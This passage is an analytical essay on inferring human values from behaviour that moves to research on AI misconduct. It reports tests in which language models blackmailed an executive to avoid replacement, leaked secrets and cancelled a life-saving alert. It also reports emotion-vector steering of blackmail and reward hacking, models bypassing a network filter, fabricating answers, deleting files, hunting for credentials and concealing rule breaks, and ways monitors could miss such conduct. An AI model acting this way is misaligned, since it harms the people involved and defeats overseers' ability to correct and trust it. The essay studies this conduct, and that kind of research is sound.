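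They then had their program infer preferences from behaviour. In one test, an agent ate doughnuts on two trips and took the long way to the cafe on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, while a version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that it preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points, so people may have been evenly divided.

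Background knowledge affected how people explained the agent's choice. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent head for the cafe twice rated temptation as the best explanation when it ended up at the doughnut shop. Participants without this background more often thought the agent did not know about a nearer doughnut shop or preferred the one it chose.

This approach can distinguish some lapses from planned wrongdoing. If the father leaves the room whenever a quarrel begins, he is acting like Beth, which suggests that he does not want to shout. If the accountant invents a supplier in March so that he can steal in September, immediate temptation does not explain his choice.

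However, the model assumes that what a person prefers well in advance is what he really wants. Suppose a father plans a harsh punishment for weeks, then relents when he sees his son's frightened face. The model could treat his mercy as a lapse from what he really wanted. Most observers would probably disagree, because people tend to believe that a person's true self is good, but they don't get that belief from the father's behaviour. Evans and colleagues used human judgments as their standard, and say researchers need to develop alternatives.

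### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, bias and weakness. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then:

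*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has a perfect description of the person's behaviour, π, so further observation would add nothing. They show that the machine could still attribute any values to the person. Their one-line proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour.

Suppose an accountant steals whenever the owner is away. These explanations all fit perfectly:

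- He values stealing on those days, and always does what he values most.
- He values nothing, and his planner simply makes him steal on those days.
- He values honesty on those days, and always does what he values least.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three above add very little to that, so they are among the simplest possible. Reversing both the values and the planner also takes very little extra code, so the theory that someone wants the opposite of what he seems to want is about as simple as the theory it reverses.

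A sensible explanation, such as that a man is honest but has a weakness for money, has to specify how strong the weakness is and when it affects him. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that it is more complex than the absurd ones. Their results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

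*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that researchers could learn more about people's values by changing those people's circumstances and observing how their behaviour changes. This can help if the researchers already know how people choose. It does not remove Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the policy π already includes what the person would do in every circumstance.

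Looking inside the person might help more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his confident manner that he will win. If Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. To do the same with a person, a researcher would first have to know what the person's brain activity means.

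Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. They conclude that machines need "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share some such assumptions.

A designer could apply the view that passion overrides reason by instructing a machine to give less weight to what people do in a rage, on the assumption that their calmer choices show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann do not propose this, and their proof implies that the machine could not learn from behaviour alone whether the assumption was right. The assumption would also favour the wrong values in someone who plans his crimes calmly and feels pity only in the heat of the moment.

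### Work in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) uses a model of how people learn one another's values to conclude that "the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself". This need not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because a model of how people choose supplies the kind of assumption they say is necessary. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who choose badly at first because they are still learning what works. Their mistakes should become rarer with practice, but bad choices caused by a bad temper may not.

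Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who misperceive the results of their actions. Suppose shouting makes a boy behave 40% of the time, but his father mistakes half of the failures for successes. He will think shouting works 70% of the time, since 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. Biechy and colleagues prove that someone with a fixed bias like this acts exactly like an unbiased person in a world where the action works as often as the biased person believes. A machine that saw only the father's actions couldn't tell whether he was biased or shouting really worked 70% of the time.

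They also prove that intervening can reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. If the machine arranged for shouting to fail many times in a row, an unbiased father would give it up, while a biased father who was already confident enough that it works would explain the failures away and continue. The test can fail when the bias is fixed. For instance, a father who recognised every failure but overlooked some successes would see a run of failures just as an unbiased father would. Even when the test works, the machine has to manipulate people's lives to learn what they want.

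Developers face a version of this problem when they train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a program uses the noisy-choice formula to infer how good each answer is, usually with the same β for every comparison. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate how likely each choice was to come from a known bias, such as the sunk-cost fallacy, and lowered β for the choices that seemed biased.

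The main test used artificial feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on it in the usual way gave the right answer only 1.8% of the time. Training with the adjusted β instead raised the model's accuracy from 42.4% to 67.6%.

This method could reverse the conclusion about the accountant's values. Suppose a judge sets β at 1 for each honest choice and 0.1 for each theft. The values that best fit his behaviour would then favour honesty by about 1.3 points, even though he steals 80% of the time. But this result depends on the judge's decision to treat theft as a bias. A judge that treated honesty as timidity could swap the two numbers.

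Horter and colleagues tested biases, not misconduct. Their questions had answers that the researchers could treat as correct, whereas psychologists have no comparable set of answers for greed or cruelty. The method also worked only where the judge could recognise the bias. For the four biases on which the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the trained model improved by one percentage point or less. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but think decades of psychological research justify doing so for these biases.

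The general problem remains open. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) still describes behaviour as incomplete evidence of people's intentions and values.

### What people aspire to

Another response is to rely less on behaviour and more on the kind of people we want to be. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that akrasia, or weakness of will, and the institutions that exploit it sustain each other, as when someone scrolls through videos late at night on an app designed to hold attention. An AI that learned from those choices would infer that the person wanted to lose sleep.

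But many of the flaws they discuss are sincere convictions. They cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Those adults are acting on their values when they physically punish a child. Others who do so may be acting against their own judgment, or may think it acceptable but not necessary.

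Kazeev and Phan would therefore hold AI to a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people prefer. That standard would stop an assistant from helping the accountant embezzle. It is less clear how it would apply to hitting children, which they note is lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate assistant could tell parents that hitting harms children, but this would not persuade a parent who thought obedience was worth the harm.

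### Extrapolated volition

Two decades earlier, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more ambitious proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A superintelligent AI would first work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky did not trust any programmer to write down the right moral principles, so he wanted this process to choose what came next, including a replacement for itself. He considered the essay partly obsolete within two days of writing it, but people still discuss the idea.

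Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind would find that his real motive is hatred and that he made up the justification. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes one day to be free of it. If he felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

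In Fred's case, Yudkowsky comes close to the passion-over-reason view. Fred accepts a principle that condemns the killing, hatred has led him to plan it anyway, and reducing the hatred would stop him. But the hatred loses its influence because Fred himself wants to be rid of it, not because it is a passion. Yudkowsky considered including people's compassion in the process and leaving out their hatred, but preferred to let the outcome depend on their own wish to be better.

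### Whether reflection removes cruelty

That condition creates a problem when people endorse their own cruelty. Jim, the racist in the story by Newman and colleagues, sometimes feels drawn to treat people equally and wishes he could stop. If reflection made him more the person he wished he were, he might lose those feelings and advance his own race without hesitation, becoming more consistent but also more cruel.

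One good reply is that Jim would also know more. If he thinks other races are less intelligent or feel less pain, he would learn that he is wrong, and he might give up his principles. Yudkowsky expected future generations to look back on some of today's practices as people now look back on slavery. However, this reply does not cover a torturer who knows exactly how much his victim suffers and enjoys it for that reason, because he has no false belief to correct.

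Yudkowsky can answer that the process would combine everyone's wishes, so the torturer's victims and everyone who cares about them would strongly oppose what he wants. He also pointed out that anyone who calls humanity rotten is judging it by a better standard, and that this standard comes from a human mind. The process is meant to find it there. But the standard may exist in only some people, and it may not prevail.

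Suppose only 20% of people would turn out to be kind on reflection. The other 80% might accept a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. The rule would not harm selfish voters, and the victims could not vote because they would not exist yet. Yudkowsky considered this kind of outcome "a real possibility". He guessed that most people do want to be better, but called his evidence for this worthless.

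A moral rationalist might hope that enough reflection would lead everyone to the same moral truth. Yudkowsky replied that if a moral argument would persuade every open-minded listener, the process would find it, but he doubted that one exists. Experiments that gave people extra time to think do not settle whether reflection would bring everyone to the same truth, because a few more seconds in a laboratory are very different from many years of learning and argument.

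Reflection also may not have a single end point. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that people cannot always defer to the self they would become under ideal conditions, and must actively create themselves. If so, whether Jim becomes kinder or crueller might depend on whether he first spends years with the people he despises or with other racists. In a later essay, Carlsmith notes that the reasoning behind fears of AI can extend to humans, whose values on reflection might not deserve trust either. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise avoids assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent end point, and concentrates on more immediate goals.

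Yudkowsky refused to write a list of rights into the process, though it could have ruled out torture. He thought that if he wrote ten rights he would get at least three wrong, and that programmers should not decide for humanity. Instead he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. But he expected even a good future to contain something that would horrify people today, just as interracial marriage would have disgusted most American abolitionists in 1800. A judge who recoiled at the outcome would have only present-day values for deciding whether it was cruel or just unfamiliar.

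## Emotion representations and misconduct in Claude models

An observer can't always tell whether a shouting father wants to shout or has lost his temper. With a language model, researchers can also measure and change what happens inside it while it acts. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put models into situations where many of them chose blackmail. In 2026, it looked inside newer models for activity that corresponds to emotions, and altered that activity to see whether the models behaved better or worse.

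### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes tests in which each model played "Alex", an AI agent that could read all the email at a fictional company and send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was abandoning that goal and that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had the opposite goal. They also showed that Kyle was having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him, though nobody told it to.

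The researchers tested 16 models, 100 times each. They also ran one version with only the threat of replacement and another with only a conflict over goals. In the goal-conflict version, the misconduct was leaking secret defence blueprints to a company that claimed to share the model's goal. The table shows how often seven of the models misbehaved.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflicting goals | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: conflicting goals only |
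|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was a single one by Llama 4 Maverick.

GPT-4.1 behaved much like Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off only because it has a goal to pursue. It never blackmailed anyone just to survive, but it did in most runs when its goal was at stake. Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain this way, because it blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs even though it had no assigned goal and the emails said its replacement would have the same priorities. In such runs, some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about the replacement, while others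 asserted that self-preservation was critical.

The models' written reasoning seldom looked like a loss of control. In a demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options with their advantages and drawbacks, including doing nothing, before writing to Kyle. Grok 3 Beta called blackmail "risky and unethical" but thought it might be the most effective way to get a delay. If this reasoning reflects how the models made their decisions, the Knowledge claim is true of them and the Lapse claim is false. But Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its behaviour.

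Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, but in only 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Direct prohibitions helped less. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a more contrived test, seven of the ten models included cancelled an emergency alert in more than half of their runs, leaving Kyle to die in an overheated server room.

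These rates do not measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The researchers revised the prompts repeatedly until two Claude models misbehaved, and they closed off the harmless options. For example, the emails implied that Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that nobody could reach the board. Anthropic also mentions "Chekhov's gun", the expectation that a gun shown in the first act of a play will be fired later. A model trained on fiction may use a secret affair because such details usually matter to the plot. Anthropic knew of no such misconduct outside its tests. The differences between conditions are better evidence than the rates themselves, because the same artificial story produced almost no misconduct when it contained neither a threat nor a conflict.

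The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed Kyle in 59 of the 107 where it said the situation was real and in 21 of the 324 where it said it was in a test. This suggests that artificial tests may understate how often the model would resort to blackmail in a real situation. However, the runs are grouped by what the model said, so whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made it more willing to blackmail him.

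### How the researchers found emotion vectors

As a language model reads and writes, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how researchers found patterns in these numbers that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and asked the model to write short stories in which characters felt each one. They then fed the stories back into the model and identified the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion, called an emotion vector. Researchers can measure how far the model's activations point in the direction of each vector at any moment.

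They can also push the activity in that direction, which is called steering:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the model's activity, v is the emotion vector, and α sets how strongly the emotion is added or, if α is negative, subtracted. If the behaviour changes, the vector affects it rather than merely accompanying it.

The vectors passed several checks before the researchers used them to study misconduct. When a user claimed to have taken a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose towards a fatal level. The researchers also had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, ranging from taking on something important to helping someone defraud the elderly. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions, and adding one of these vectors while it read an option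 made it more likely to choose that option.

Anthropic thinks the model acquired these patterns mainly by learning to predict human writing, since an angry customer and a satisfied one write different messages. Later training turned it into an assistant and changed how strongly some vectors activate, raising "gloomy" and lowering "exasperated". The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, so while the model writes a story they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to tracking the assistant's. Anthropic calls them "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour roughly as emotions do in people, and does not claim that the model feels anything.

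### Steering towards desperation and calm

The researchers then returned to the blackmail scenario with an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose released version rarely blackmails anyone. The "desperate" vector activated when the model read the executive's plea to a colleague to keep quiet about the affair. Its activation rose again when the model, as Alex, reasoned that it had seven minutes left and decided on blackmail.

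Without steering, the snapshot chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering towards desperation raised the rate, and steering towards calm lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that, in the full study, steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and the opposite steering reduced it to zero.

This is the closest thing in AI research to direct support for the Remedy claim, that less passion means less wrongdoing. The results for other emotions support it less. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which lost it its leverage and still harmed the executive. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail. Nervousness seems to have held the model back, as fear of being caught holds back many people, so removing every emotion equally would have removed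 this restraint along with the emotions that encouraged blackmail.

Desperation had a similar effect on reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing the intended task. In one coding task, the model had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow, so it wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists and would not work for lists in general. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating and fell once the shortcut passed. Across a set of such tasks, adding desperation increased cheating and adding calm reduced it.

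The model sometimes cheated without sounding emotional. When the researchers subtracted its representation of calm, it wrote in capitals, asked whether it was supposed to cheat and celebrated when the tests passed. Adding desperation increased cheating by as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A supervisor who checked only its tone would have missed the cheating in those cases.

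### Relaxed models and destructive actions

Five days after publishing these results, Anthropic reported nearly the opposite for a different kind of misconduct. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, investigates why the model sometimes took drastic steps while helping with software. It might delete files without being asked, overwrite a colleague's work, or change a live database when someone had only asked a question about it.

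The researchers took real transcripts from inside the company, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and had an earlier version of the model continue from there many times. It was less likely to do damage when it stopped to think first, apparently because thinking made the risks more prominent. They then steered it with three groups of vectors:

- Adding pleasant, quiet emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model think less and do more damage.
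- Adding frustration or paranoia made it think more and do less damage.
- Adding character traits such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" also made it think more and do less damage.

The pattern also appeared without steering. Representations of pleasant emotions were more active before destructive steps than before harmless ones in similar transcripts, and those of unpleasant emotions were less active. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected and suggests a comparison with people, who tend to brood and feel less able to act when they are in a bad mood but go ahead when they are content. A relaxed homeowner, for example, may cut through a cable without checking it first.

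The table sets these findings beside those for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Change to the model | Model | Misconduct | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More desperate | Sonnet 4.5 | Blackmail and reward hacking | More |
| More calm | Sonnet 4.5 | Blackmail and reward hacking | Less |
| Less nervous | Sonnet 4.5 | Blackmail | More |
| More peaceful or relaxed | Mythos Preview | Destructive actions | More |
| More frustrated or paranoid | Mythos Preview | Destructive actions | Less |

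These results need not conflict. To blackmail someone, a model has to notice an opportunity and work out a plan, so longer reasoning can lead to the harm. A model can delete the wrong files without planning to, and brief reasoning can prevent the mistake. In the earlier experiments on cooperation and honesty, deliberation likewise helped in some situations and not in others. But the two studies also used different models and vectors, and nobody has reported steering one model with the same emotions on both kinds of misconduct.

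The "desperate" representation became active in Mythos Preview when the model failed at a task. In one session, a tool it needed returned no output, and it tried 847 times to get around the problem. "Frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology. In some other sessions, Anthropic saw "desperate" or "frustrated" rise before reward hacking.

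An engineer therefore could not make a model safe just by strengthening its representation of calm. Doing so might prevent some blackmail, but it might also lead the model to delete more files and flatter users more. *The Geometry of Yes* reports that the study of Sonnet 4.5 linked "loving", "happy" and "calm" to telling users what they want to hear, and that suppressing pleasant emotions reduced the flattery but made the model harsher.

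### Tests on other models

Outside researchers van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found similar emotion vectors in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, two models that anyone can download. In both, the main difference between the vectors correlated with how pleasant each emotion is, at 0.76 and 0.83, close to the 0.81 reported for Claude. This pattern appeared at different stages of processing in the two models. In Gemma, it was strong early and fell sharply later.

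Steering has been harder to reproduce. In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, most checks succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B, but steering pushed behaviour in the wrong direction. *Under Pressure* (2026) reports a pilot in which two very small models had to choose between a proper solution and a shortcut. Steering towards calm lowered the larger model's chance of taking the shortcut from 52% to 45%, but raised the smaller one's from 16% to 27%. The pilot used only four prompts, so each change is weak evidence on its own.

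*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail scenario with Gemma 4 31B, which chose blackmail in 86% of runs without steering. Adding calm reduced this to 82%, adding desperation raised it to 89%, and subtracting calm raised it to 91%. These changes are in the expected direction but much smaller than Claude's. The high starting rate left little room for desperation to increase blackmail, but it does not explain why adding calm reduced it so little.

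The most informative replication used Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model, and checked whether steering had simply broken it. Steering a model hard enough in any direction makes it write nonsense, which would also stop it from blackmailing anyone. The experimenter therefore also measured how often the output still made sense, and compared the emotion vector with four random directions.

| Steering | Blackmail | Output that made sense |
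|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Towards calm | 13% | 100% |
| Towards calm, twice as strong | 0% | 73% |
| Towards desperation | 80% | 80% |
| Towards desperation, twice as strong | 0% | 7% |
| Random directions, at the stronger setting | 0% | 0% |

Mild steering toward calm cut blackmail by more than four-fifths without degrading the model's text, so the drop is hard to attribute to the steering breaking the model. The increase with steering toward desperation is much less certain. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, so a rise from 67% to 80% means two or three more cases of blackmail.

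The same experimenter also looked for the decision itself in the model's activity. Activity at the end of the model's reasoning predicted fairly well whether it was about to blackmail Kyle, but activity when it first noticed that it had leverage did not. Pushing the model along this "decision" direction hardly changed what it did, although the direction was about 75% aligned with the one for desperation. One explanation is that the emotional part drives blackmail. But the two pushes also differed in strength and in where they were applied to the model, which could explain the result instead, so the comparison does not yet show that emotion matters more than the decision.

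### Whether the vectors represent emotions

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, offers an explanation of the Claude results that does not involve emotions. She suggests that a model represents features of its situation, such as how many options it has left, whether anyone is watching and whether a step can be undone, and then does what usually comes next in such a situation. Because people describe situations in emotional language, a researcher who looks for "desperation" will find whatever part of the model's representation of running out of options matches that word. Steering with the "desperation" vector would then work because the vector is a proxy for the situation.

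Peiris points out that "paranoid" is an emotional state and "perfectionist" is a character trait, yet both made Mythos Preview more careful, possibly by making it treat its situation as risky. She also cites a session in which the model tried to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The "desperate" representation grew stronger during its honest attempts and weaker when it settled for a trivial special case. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" grew stronger as it presented a final proof that was wrong. Peiris finds satisfaction odd here because the model had achieved nothing. She thinks a change from "stuck" to "finished" explains every step.

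That example is weaker than it looks, because a student who hands in a wrong proof may well feel relieved to be done. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the model's writing should have looked desperate. But people often hide desperation in what they say, and their actions can still reveal it. Her own account could also be made to fit almost any result, since a researcher can describe any episode as a kind of situation. She makes the same complaint about the emotional account when its defenders match a different emotion to each kind of misconduct.

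She proposes a test that could count against her view. In two episodes, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid what they had done. The system card analyses these episodes using features, which are patterns that a program extracts from the model's activity and researchers then label, but it reports no emotion vectors for them. If the features for concealment were active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, emotions would not account for something important in the misconduct. Clear activity in the emotion vectors would favour Anthropic's interpretation.

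Anthropic suggests monitoring for spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning of misconduct. If Peiris is right, this would miss a model that breaks rules while in a state that doesn't match any human emotion. Even if she is wrong, it could miss destructive actions like those in Mythos Preview, because the model was relaxed when it took them. Anthropic also warns that training models to hide emotional language could teach them to mask the underlying activity without removing it.

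Goldenberg and Gross, two psychologists, accept that the vectors represent emotion *concepts* but doubt that they work as emotions. In their view, emotions have two functions, which are to interpret a situation according to what matters to the person and to reorganise how the person responds. When a frightened hiker sees a bear, her attention narrows to it, she decides faster, and her body prepares to run. Goldenberg and Gross find partial evidence of the first function in Claude, but they note that brain scans have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion, so a single stable "fear" vector may be closer to the meaning of a word than to an episode of fear. For the second function, they find no narrowing of attention or faster decisions, only changes in the model's output.

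Their argument concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the Mythos Preview results are a partial answer to it. Frustration made Mythos Preview deliberate more before acting, so it changed how the model responded as well as what it wrote. This is still not the sustained change across several processes at once that they ask for. But a vector that reliably changes how often a model deletes files is useful to a developer worried about deletions, whether or not psychologists would call it an emotion.

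### Acting while registering the transgression

The passion-over-reason view also requires that the wrongdoer know better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake and is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". This sounds like akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment.

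Part of the evidence comes from a tool that translates the model's activity into short English descriptions. In one test, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, then tried to get past the filter, and the tool's output described this as a deliberate bypass. In another test, someone asked the model about a missing image, and it described the image in detail while the tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned fabrication. But these descriptions can be made up, and Anthropic cautions that they show only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about them.

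*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) discusses an agent that believes something while also believing that it is not justified in doing so. It draws a distinction that helps to separate what "aware" could mean here. A system may *contain* information that an outsider could find in it, *use* that information when it decides, or have it *available* when it assesses itself. We usually assume that these go together in people. A shoplifter who knows he is stealing could say so, and the knowledge might stop him. A language model can have some of these without the others.

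The translations are evidence that Mythos 5 contains information about the transgression. The best evidence that a model uses such information comes from Mythos Preview. In one session, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while that model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. When researchers strongly amplified the feature, the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but only because the model no longer came up with the idea. In some other cases, moderate amplification made misconduct more likely, while strong amplification prevented it. Anthropic infers that such features carry both the idea of the act and a warning against it, and that a strong enough warning triggers something like guilt.

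It is much less clear whether the model can use the information in its own assessment. Mythos 5 did not mention the bypass or the fabrication in what it wrote. It may have withheld the information, or the processing that produces its explanations may have had no access to it.

An agent that passed all three tests might still not be akratic. A courier who runs a red light knows that it is illegal, but if he thinks the delivery matters more, he is acting on his judgment. Anthropic speculates that something similar happened in the search for credentials, where the drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. In another session, Mythos Preview agreed that a safety filter had been right to block it and immediately planned a way around the block. A translation of its activity described the plan as legitimate. That is closer to moral disengagement, because the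 model seems to have had an excuse. It also differs from the behavior of a psychopath who knows the rule and does not care, though the two would be hard to distinguish from a transcript.

Passion is also missing, at least from the destructive actions, which tended to follow pleasant, calm emotions. Aristotle described an impetuous kind of akrasia, in which a person acts before deliberating. The relaxed model also skips deliberation, but Aristotle thought the impetuous person did so because of strong feeling.

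For Aristotle, good and bad conduct express a stable character that a person develops over time. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues that a machine would need three things to have such a character: internal regulation that gives it something at stake, continuity over time, and a picture of itself that connects its history to lasting values. The emotion vectors show that emotion concepts affect behaviour, but they mostly track the current text and do not amount to a character of this kind. If Zare is right, a model has no settled commitments to act against. Someone could reply that a single akratic act requires only a judgment at the time, so a person with no fixed character can still eat a cake he has just decided not to eat.

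One fault does look like acting against an intention. In roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, Mythos Preview set out to write one word but wrote another, noticed the mistake, and then repeatedly made it again. In 40 examples, the activation of vectors such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose when the wrong word first appeared and fell when the model recovered, so the frustration seems to have followed the failure. Anthropic suspects that memorised sequences cause the fault, which would make it more like a habit than giving in to temptation.

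Agolli warns that if a model registers a transgression and commits it anyway, training its actions and assessments to agree can go wrong, because the model can learn to approve of whatever it does. The assessment is also not always the better guide. In the story by Newman and colleagues, the racist behaved best when he acted on kind feelings that his own judgment condemned. Agolli would instead let a negative assessment trigger a closer check without settling whether the model should act. For example, if a coding agent's activity signalled a transgression as it was about to wipe a database, the agent could pause and ask the owner first.
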